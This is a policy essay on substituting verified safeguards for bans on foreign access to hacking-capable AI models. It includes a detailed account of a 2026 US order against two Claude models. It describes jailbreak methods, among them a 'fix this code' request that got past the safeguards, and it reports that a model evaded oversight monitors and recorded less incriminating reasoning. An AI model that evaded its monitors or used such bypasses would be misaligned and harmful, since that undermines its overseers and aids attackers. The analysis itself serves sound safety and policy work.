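# Can Verified Safeguards Substitute for Denying Foreign Access to Dangerous AI Models?

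## What a regulator is choosing between

The most capable AI models can find security flaws in software and write code that exploits them. This ability can help companies repair their systems and criminals break into them. The firms that build these models sell them worldwide, so a government with authority over such a firm has to decide what to do about customers abroad. It can impose a ban, which denies the model to some or all foreign users regardless of its safeguards. Or it can grant a conditional license, which lets the provider serve foreign users as long as it keeps certain safeguards working and somebody verifies that it does. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse. The United States tried a ban in June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models. It relented after 18 days, once Anthropic had strengthened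 its safeguards.

There are steps in between. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out a range of responses to a safeguard failure. From mildest to most severe, a provider can patch the particular flaw, correct its safeguards more widely, restrict access to people with verified identities, or cut off the public.

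At both ends of that range, a provider that has to exclude foreigners must first know which of its users are foreign. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so an order aimed at foreigners took the models away from everyone, including Americans. Unlike a ban, a license requires a good deal of confidence in the safeguards, and how much confidence a regulator can reasonably have depends first on where the model runs.

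### Hosted access and copies of the weights

An AI model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most customers have only hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet, often through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the provider's servers send back answers. As Rozenshtein explains, the weights never leave those servers.

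With hosted access, the provider can inspect each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. It can also keep records, close accounts, and replace a weak safeguard for all its customers at once. If a regulator makes these measures conditions of a license, the provider has the technical means to comply.

Suppose instead that a foreign user has the weights on their own machine. A filter that inspects requests is a separate program, so the user can leave it out. The provider receives no records of use and has no account to close. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is carried in the weights, but the user can change the weights by training the model further (fine-tuning). A license could still forbid all this, but it would rely on the user's promise, with no technical means of enforcement. Nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it has been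 released.

Outside testing shows how easily a model's safeguards can be separated from it. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the biosecurity group several variants of one underlying model, made for testing. Some had full production safeguards, one lacked the separate biological filters, and one had no biological safeguards. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the filters and without OpenAI's consent, though removing the model's refusals as well would take some work. A conditional license is therefore mainly useful for hosted access.

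### One dangerous request and four safeguards

A user abroad might want a model to find a way into a particular company's network and write the code to break in. Four safeguards could stop that user, and each relies on different information.

Users need an account, and when they apply for one, the provider can run a know-your-customer check. The check verifies who the customer is, who owns it if it is a firm, and what it wants the service for. Because the check happens before the customer sends any requests, the provider learns only what the applicant declares and what documents or databases can confirm. It cannot tell what the applicant will later ask for, or whether the applicant will resell the access to someone else.

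When the user types the request, a classifier, which is a separate and smaller AI system, inspects it and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Another classifier can do the same to the answer. Some classifiers instead inspect the activations, the model's internal signals while it works, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes adding classifiers of this kind to catch cyber abuse. No classifier has direct access to the user's purpose, and the target's own security staff might legitimately type exactly the same request. A classifier that handles one conversation at a time will also miss an attacker who splits the job into harmless-looking pieces across several conversations, a weakness that OpenAI says it has worked to reduce.

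The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The model can use the whole conversation, including context that a small classifier would miss, but the attacker controls what goes into it. A jailbreak is a way of wording or wrapping a request so that it gets past the safeguards. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts are not independent (a model that has refused a request once will probably refuse it again), and an attacker must also get past the other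 safeguards. But the refusal rate per request is easy to mistake for the share of attackers whom the model stops, which is probably lower.

The last safeguard is monitoring, in which the provider looks for patterns in an account's activity, either as it happens or afterwards. Forty questions about one company's login system in a single night are suspicious, even if any one of them would mean little. But by the time the provider spots the pattern, the dangerous answer may already have gone out. The provider also can't see what the user does with an answer, so it cannot know whether anyone carried out the attack. OpenAI also monitors its models' own conduct, using systems that read their written reasoning for signs of unauthorized action, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. The model also sometimes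 evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

The safeguards can make up for one another's gaps if the provider passes information between them. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests and the monitoring systems take in more context. But all of these measures burden honest users through false positives, which are harmless requests or legitimate users that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. OpenAI warned before the release that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no direct connection to cybersecurity. If a regulator asks for stricter safeguards, false positives will usually increase too.

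### What the safeguards hold back

This trouble is worthwhile only if a model without safeguards is dangerous, and there is recent evidence that some are. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, published the results of a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defense, reviewed the design. The work took five months. The models had to plan an attack, chain many steps together and recover from their own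 failures without human help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, had come out only in July. UK AISI seems to have been struck as much by how the models succeeded as by how often. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

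The test also had limits, some of which may overstate the models' abilities and others understate them. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was watching it, so the test did not show whether the models could have escaped notice. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer openings. A setup error let them reach more internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker already inside the network would, so the test cannot separate breaking in from moving around afterwards. UK AISI still regards the results as a minimum and thinks that the models can probably do more.

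The most important detail for a regulator is that UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in the public product. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public with an ordinary account could use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a real company for $168. The tests measure how large the loss would be if the safeguards failed or the weights leaked. Separate tests are needed to measure how often the safeguards fail.

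### Three kinds of foreign user

A ban would shut out people who pose different levels of danger. Most are ordinary users, for whom the standard safeguards are a nuisance at worst. Some are defenders, who want the hacking ability to find holes in their own systems before someone else does. They need the safeguards loosened, and a provider can do that only for people it has vetted. OpenAI has a program for this called Daybreak. In November 2026 it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, which users apply for through Daybreak.

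Shutting such people out has drawbacks, and one may be weaker security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, argues that the June order showed allied countries that they could lose a leading model overnight. It argues that this gives them a reason to rely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to copy. Chinese companies make some of the most popular open-weight models. RUSI presents this as a risk and has no count of customers who left. If RUSI is right, a ban would move some users from models with enforceable safeguards to models without them.

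The right aim against criminals is obstruction, because they have limited money and patience. A safeguard that makes one model slow or risky to abuse may be enough to turn them away from it, but they have alternatives. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks that use AI. The agency attributes the low cost of these attacks to freely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access. Neither a ban nor a license on a hosted model will affect the open models. A provider that knows its customers has some chance of finding the resellers, because the access they sell began with somebody's account. A ban on foreign access has to deal with resellers too, since they can buy access at home and sell it abroad.

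A hostile state is the hardest case because it can pay for front companies with convincing paperwork and keep a team working on a jailbreak for months. According to Anthropic, as cited by RUSI, a Chinese state-sponsored group combined a commercially available model with its own software to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. Few regulators would want to license such a user on any conditions, so it should be denied access. But an intelligence service does not apply under its own name. A ban removes the accounts it might open directly from abroad and leaves those it can open through an intermediary, meaning a platform, reseller or other person through whom someone else reaches the model. How much a ban adds against a state therefore depends on how well the provider can identify the users behind intermediaries, and a license depends on the same ability.

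### What "verified" demands

Verifying a safeguard requires evidence about the system customers use that someone other than the provider can check. A provider's statement that its safeguards work is only a claim, even if it is true and includes a percentage. For example, OpenAI chose the jailbreak tests behind its 91.5% figure and ran them itself.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows what an outside tester can add. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, three weeks before the release. With the separate biological classifiers off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, although GPT-6 Astra had done better in the same condition. With full production safeguards, the requests failed every time. A tester who had tried only the finished product would have found nothing wrong, and no one outside OpenAI would have known that it depended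 on a single layer of protection. SecureBio reported the weakness, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in that test.

Such findings depend on access that the provider has to grant, and there is no agreed standard for how much is enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" but, as RUSI points out, does not define the term, though a license could.

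The second half of the requirement, that the evidence concern the system in use, is hard to meet because a provider can change a hosted system at any time without its customers noticing. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch. Both tests covered particular configurations at a particular time. Some changes are routine. When OpenAI announced the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, it also said that it would keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is reasonable for honest users, but a test result from before an adjustment may not hold after it. A regulator who relies on the result therefore needs to hear of the change and be able to test again.

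## The US block on foreign access to two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government had to judge a provider's safeguards within days. The model was already on sale, and nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a failure. Much of what followed took place in phone calls and private letters, so parts of this account rely on only one side's statements.

### Two products from one model

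On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing, a program through which selected organizations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair flaws in important software. Both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners, while the safeguards on Fable 5 had to prevent the public from using the same hacking ability.

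Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers for this. If one flagged a request as being about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead of Fable 5, and the user got a notice of the switch. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means training one model on large numbers of another's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, although it had tuned them broadly enough to also catch some harmless requests.

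Before the launch, Anthropic had also organized a good deal of red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous answers. One outside partner sent harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. UK AISI, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this on launch day and said it was probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out.

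According to accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew that the launch was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified officials several times and met no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had also helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

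### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way to get answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call he had scheduled about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day and added that the cyber abilities of every leading company's models worried him. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

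On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

Anthropic received a written order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., more than four hours after the call. It required the company to get a license before making either model available to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. By about 10 p.m., both models were offline for every customer.

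Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company wrote that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. (Whether export controls reach hosted access at all is a separate dispute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.)

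### Why Americans lost access too

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export." Lutnick's order applied this idea to a hosted model, so Anthropic needed to know each user's nationality. Providers usually lack this information. They can estimate a user's location from an internet connection, but location doesn't show that an engineer in Seattle is Canadian or that a tourist in Rome is American. Business accounts are harder still, because a single contract may cover hundreds of employees of various nationalities.

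Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order left no time to build one, such as a passport check, for a model the company described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic knew which organizations they were, but could not infer from that the nationalities of the people working there.

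An order that restricted access by country would have been easier to obey that evening, because Anthropic already prohibited access from within China. Front companies elsewhere could still have evaded such an order.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn for everyone and used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by cutting everyone off. The events of that Friday fit the first claim. The 1 p.m. demand was reportedly to take both models down altogether, and Transformer cites an official who said the model should stay locked until the government had hardened its own systems. It is less clear whether officials knew in advance that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest. Either way, the order was never in practice a ban on foreigners alone, so the case offers little evidence about how well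 such a ban would work.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly the administration's "AI czar", gave the government's version the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of his post, a trusted partner had found a way past the barriers between the public model and the unrestricted one. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks also thought the company's position was inconsistent. In a passage quoted by New Kerala (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" and could hardly call a jailbreak of it minor. Officials cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered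 export controls on latest AI models* claimed that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

Anthropic's side denied nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything and that the first call had included a demand but no details. Another claim was that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the original report of that claim could not specify what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

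The technical question is easier to assess, mainly because Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon paper and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shown her the paper privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Over several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

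Moussouris regarded this as ordinary defensive work and thought that nobody could block it without making the model worse for defenders. But Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that a model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to get a list of flaws. Anthropic later reported that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Its June 12 statement had left this out.

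Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same things. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws as Fable 5. For the single exploit, every model Anthropic tried produced the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. So in the Amazon examples, the capability gain (what a model lets an attacker do beyond the tools already available) was close to zero.

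This is a good answer to the claim that Amazon had unlocked the full powers of Mythos 5, because an exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write is not evidence of unusual ability. It is a weaker answer to a regulator who worries about what the next user might do. The examples were easy enough for much weaker models, so they don't show what Fable 5 would have done with code whose flaws only it could find, and nothing stopped someone from trying the same three words on harder code.

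Anthropic answers that worry with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them unlocks only those requests. Anthropic believes the Amazon researchers unlocked only requests within this margin. That may well be right, but comparing models on easy code does not establish it.

### What outsiders could check

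In an open letter, about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls and argued that several other models, some of them Chinese, could do reviews like those in the Amazon report. The signers were well placed to judge this, and anyone could test a public model by giving it code with known flaws and seeing whether it repaired them. But Fable 5 was offline, so they could not compare it with the other models, and Moussouris, who signed the letter, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper.

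She had read it, but at Anthropic's invitation. Kahn relates that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have inflamed the quarrel. Her seat on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department apparently did not help her standing with the administration. A review by someone Anthropic had picked did not settle the matter for the administration, however qualified she was.

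The government's own analysis is harder to examine than Amazon's. In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler about it. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

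CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, does publish evaluations. In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI updates included work on Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but none of the summaries on the list mentioned Fable 5.

### The less guarded model returned first

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials almost daily. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, the government asked for guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no company can supply. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse.

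The US first eased the block on June 26, for Mythos 5 only. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. He dropped the license requirement for the organizations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

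The government released Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The main protection for Mythos 5 was the choice of customers, and an official can review a list of customers and remove a name. To release Fable 5, the government had to trust classifiers to work no matter who used the model.

Access lists cause disputes too. A few weeks before the launch, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, that would receive an earlier Mythos model. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more organizations. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when asked, but the episode damaged trust. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export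 controls even before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may have triggered the order without being its only cause.

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Glasswing partners |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Organizations on the government's list |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | A set of US organizations, with talks on adding others |

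Foreign users therefore regained access to Fable 5, but access to the version with fewer safeguards remained limited after the export controls ended. In September, only selected US organizations could use that version's successor, Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### What the 99% figure measures

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behavior in the Amazon report. The company says the specific technique in that report now fails in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. As before, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

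The 99% figure covers one technique, which Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. Someone who finds "fix this code" blocked will try other words, and the figure doesn't measure how often those will work. The launch results had the same limitation. Fable 5 resisted all 30 public jailbreak techniques in one partner's test, but within days a plain request got past its safeguards.

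The figure also doesn't measure how much harm the classifier prevents. In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8, which receives the blocked requests, was one of the models that found the same flaws. An attacker blocked by the new classifier may therefore lose very little on the Amazon examples, depending on which requests Opus 4.8 answers. The classifier should matter more with difficult code, where Fable 5 is the better model, but Anthropic gives no result for that case.

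The 99% figure also leaves out false positives. A classifier that blocked every request to fix code would score 100% and be useless to programmers. Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. It also does not say how many attempts the 99% is based on, or whether anyone outside the company counted them.

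According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". As reported, this verdict includes no number, threshold or comparison with another company's model, and the public has it from Anthropic, whose product was being tested. The natural reading is that it also covers the old safeguards, whose bypass had led the government to act. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, so the verdict is compatible with the bypass. But a verdict that applies to the safeguards both before and after the repair cannot explain why the government blocked the model on June 12 and released it on June 30.

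Lutnick's official grounds for lifting the restrictions were different again. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In his June 30 letter, according to Cybersecurity News (2026), he relied on Anthropic's commitments to report risks and coordinate releases, and on an updated BIS evaluation of the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands. How much the new classifier contributed to that evaluation is not public.

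### Congress asks for the reasons

Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the government had still given no official explanation by June 18, when the models had been offline for six days. That day, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in full in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports the order was based on, whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard, what criteria it would use to restore access, and who would decide. They requested a reply by June 26.

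Kessler told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. An ordinary application to supply a single foreign customer would therefore have faced more formal review than the order that took both models away from everyone. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models, though he told a Republican critic that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

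On August 4, five Democratic senators were still asking how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from a flaw that a company can repair, and either of these from an ability too dangerous to release (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, but complained that the department and Anthropic had negotiated the outcome out of public view.

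### A ban replaced without a standard

The June case shows that a government can lift a ban in exchange for better safeguards and promises to maintain them. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 without the perfect guardrails that officials had reportedly demanded at first.

It is much harder to say which part of the exchange led the government to lift the controls. Anthropic trained a classifier, CAISI tested it, and the company made commitments about future releases. Government agencies also had more than two weeks to prepare their own systems, which one official had named as the condition for unlocking the model. Any one of these might have been enough, or all of them might have been necessary. The critics at Transformer had observed in June that the order followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. The government published no threshold when it lifted the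 controls either, so another provider could do everything Anthropic did and still not know whether its model would pass.

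## Deciding how strong safeguards must be to replace a ban

A regulator who wants to publish a threshold, so that providers know beforehand what will pass, needs a way to compare a license with a ban. Simple arithmetic goes a long way. The misuse to expect from abroad depends on how many hostile actors want the model, what share of them get access, what share of those defeat the safeguards, and the capability gain, which is what the model then adds to the tools they already have:

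*misuse = hostile actors × share with access × share who defeat the safeguards × capability gain*

A ban lowers the share of people with access to the model, while safeguards lower the share of users who get past them. A government can use both at once because they act on different terms. Neither affects the capability gain, which depends on what other models can do.

### An illustrative hundred attackers

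Suppose, as a hypothetical illustration, that 100 hostile actors abroad want a model's hacking ability. A ban keeps out 80, and the other 20 evade it. If the model has no safeguards, all 20 gain the ability. Under a license, customer checks turn away half, so 50 get accounts. If 2% of those defeat the safeguards, 1 actor gains the ability. Combining the ban with the same safeguards would lower that to an average of 0.4.

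| Rule | Actors with access | Actors with the dangerous capability | The same, once a universal jailbreak is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no safeguards | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| License with safeguards | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Ban with safeguards | 20 | 0.4 | 20 |

Leaving the last column aside for now, the license easily beats a ban without safeguards, even if its safeguards aren't very good. It lets in two and a half times as many attackers as the ban, so it does better as long as fewer than 40% of them get past the safeguards.

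A license should usually be compared with a ban that also includes safeguards. A provider that sells a model to the public at home already needs safeguards against domestic criminals, and leaving them on for foreigners who evade the ban costs almost nothing. (A model like Mythos 5, which goes to vetted customers with its cyber safeguards off, is an exception.) For a public model, the license therefore carries more misuse risk than the ban, because it exposes the same safeguards to more attackers. In the example, it adds 0.6 of an attacker. A regulator can justify the license only if the benefits of foreign access outweigh this added risk.

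The multiplication is valid only if skill at evading a ban is unrelated to skill at defeating safeguards. An intelligence service that can set up a convincing front company can probably also pay for a good jailbreak. Suppose that only two of the hundred attackers can defeat the safeguards, and that both can get an account under either rule. Then two succeed under both the license and the ban with safeguards, so the ban adds no protection against the attackers a government fears most. It would be sensible to run the calculation separately for criminals and states, especially as one successful state may do more damage than all the criminals together.

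### When one jailbreak works for everyone

If somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the share of attackers who defeat the safeguards rises from 2% to nearly 100%. The license then leaves 50 attackers with the dangerous capability, while the ban leaves 20, with or without safeguards.

How much a public universal jailbreak matters depends on how long it works. If it works for a share *p* of the year, the license leaves an average of 1 + 49*p* attackers and the ban with safeguards leaves 0.4 + 19.6*p*, so the license adds 0.6 + 29.4*p* attackers. In this example, when *p* is about 2%, or roughly one week a year, the two terms are about equal, and the week with a working jailbreak adds about as much risk as the rest of the year.

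A standard that covers only how often safeguards fail on an ordinary day can therefore miss half or more of the problem. It also has to cover how fast the provider notices and repairs a general failure. Hosted access helps here because the provider can replace a broken classifier for every customer at once. The yearly average still somewhat understates the license's risk, though. An attacker may get everything they need in the first hour, and an intelligence service that finds a universal jailbreak will probably keep it secret, so the provider may never learn that it has something to repair.

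Anthropic, which expects such failures, wrote on June 12 that it aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to catch their use quickly. To help do this, it had begun keeping customer data on Fable 5 for 30 days, which it said had real downsides with customers. When the model returned, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, which fit the formula fairly well. Capability gain and breadth (how many different offensive tasks the technique unlocks) describe what a successful attacker gets. Ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how many attackers succeed. Nearly everyone can succeed with a technique that is all over the internet and works on the first try, but only a few can if it takes an expert many attempts.

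Anthropic's proposal does not set the score at which a government should act. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and a regulator would presumably want to step in well before that.

### Help that is available elsewhere

If attackers can get the same help from another model, the capability gain is close to zero, and so is the misuse that either a ban or a license prevents. If a freely available model offers nine-tenths of the help, the 20, 1 and 0.4 attackers in the example count for only 2, 0.1 and 0.04, and the ban's advantage over the license shrinks to a tenth of its original size.

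Export officials call this foreign availability and have had a procedure for assessing it for decades. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* requires that the item in fact be available to the country in question, come from a source outside the United States, exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and be of comparable quality, including function and performance. A company can submit evidence, and the Commerce Secretary then has four months to decide. Even if the Secretary finds foreign availability, the President can keep the control on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the other supplier countries to remove the alternative. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a 1988 amendment barred unilateral national security controls on anything available abroad. The current U.S. Code is milder, stating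 that such controls are generally less effective.

Some of these conditions carry over to AI easily. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so quantity is hardly an issue for an attacker with enough computing power. The condition about non-US sources matters because the US government can try to restrict American models but has no such power over a Chinese model whose weights anyone can already download. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, calls it hypocritical that the June order left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone although GPT-5.5 offered the same broad ability. This is a fair complaint about what the order achieved, but the government could have tried to restrict GPT-5.5 too.

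Comparable quality takes the most work to establish. A regulator would have to give the same tasks and budget to the hosted model without its safeguards, since that is what a successful attacker gets, and to the best alternatives in whatever form an attacker would use them. The tasks must be hard enough to separate the models, which the Amazon examples were not. The regulator should also test the alternatives in combination. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes how two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to those of Mythos by running several older open-weight models in parallel. However, the firms searched the same code as Mythos, and flaws are probably easier to find where somebody has already shown that some exist.

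Governments have begun to run tests of this kind. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. Refusals hardly hindered the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused a few tasks, the testers asked again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive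 cyber tasks.

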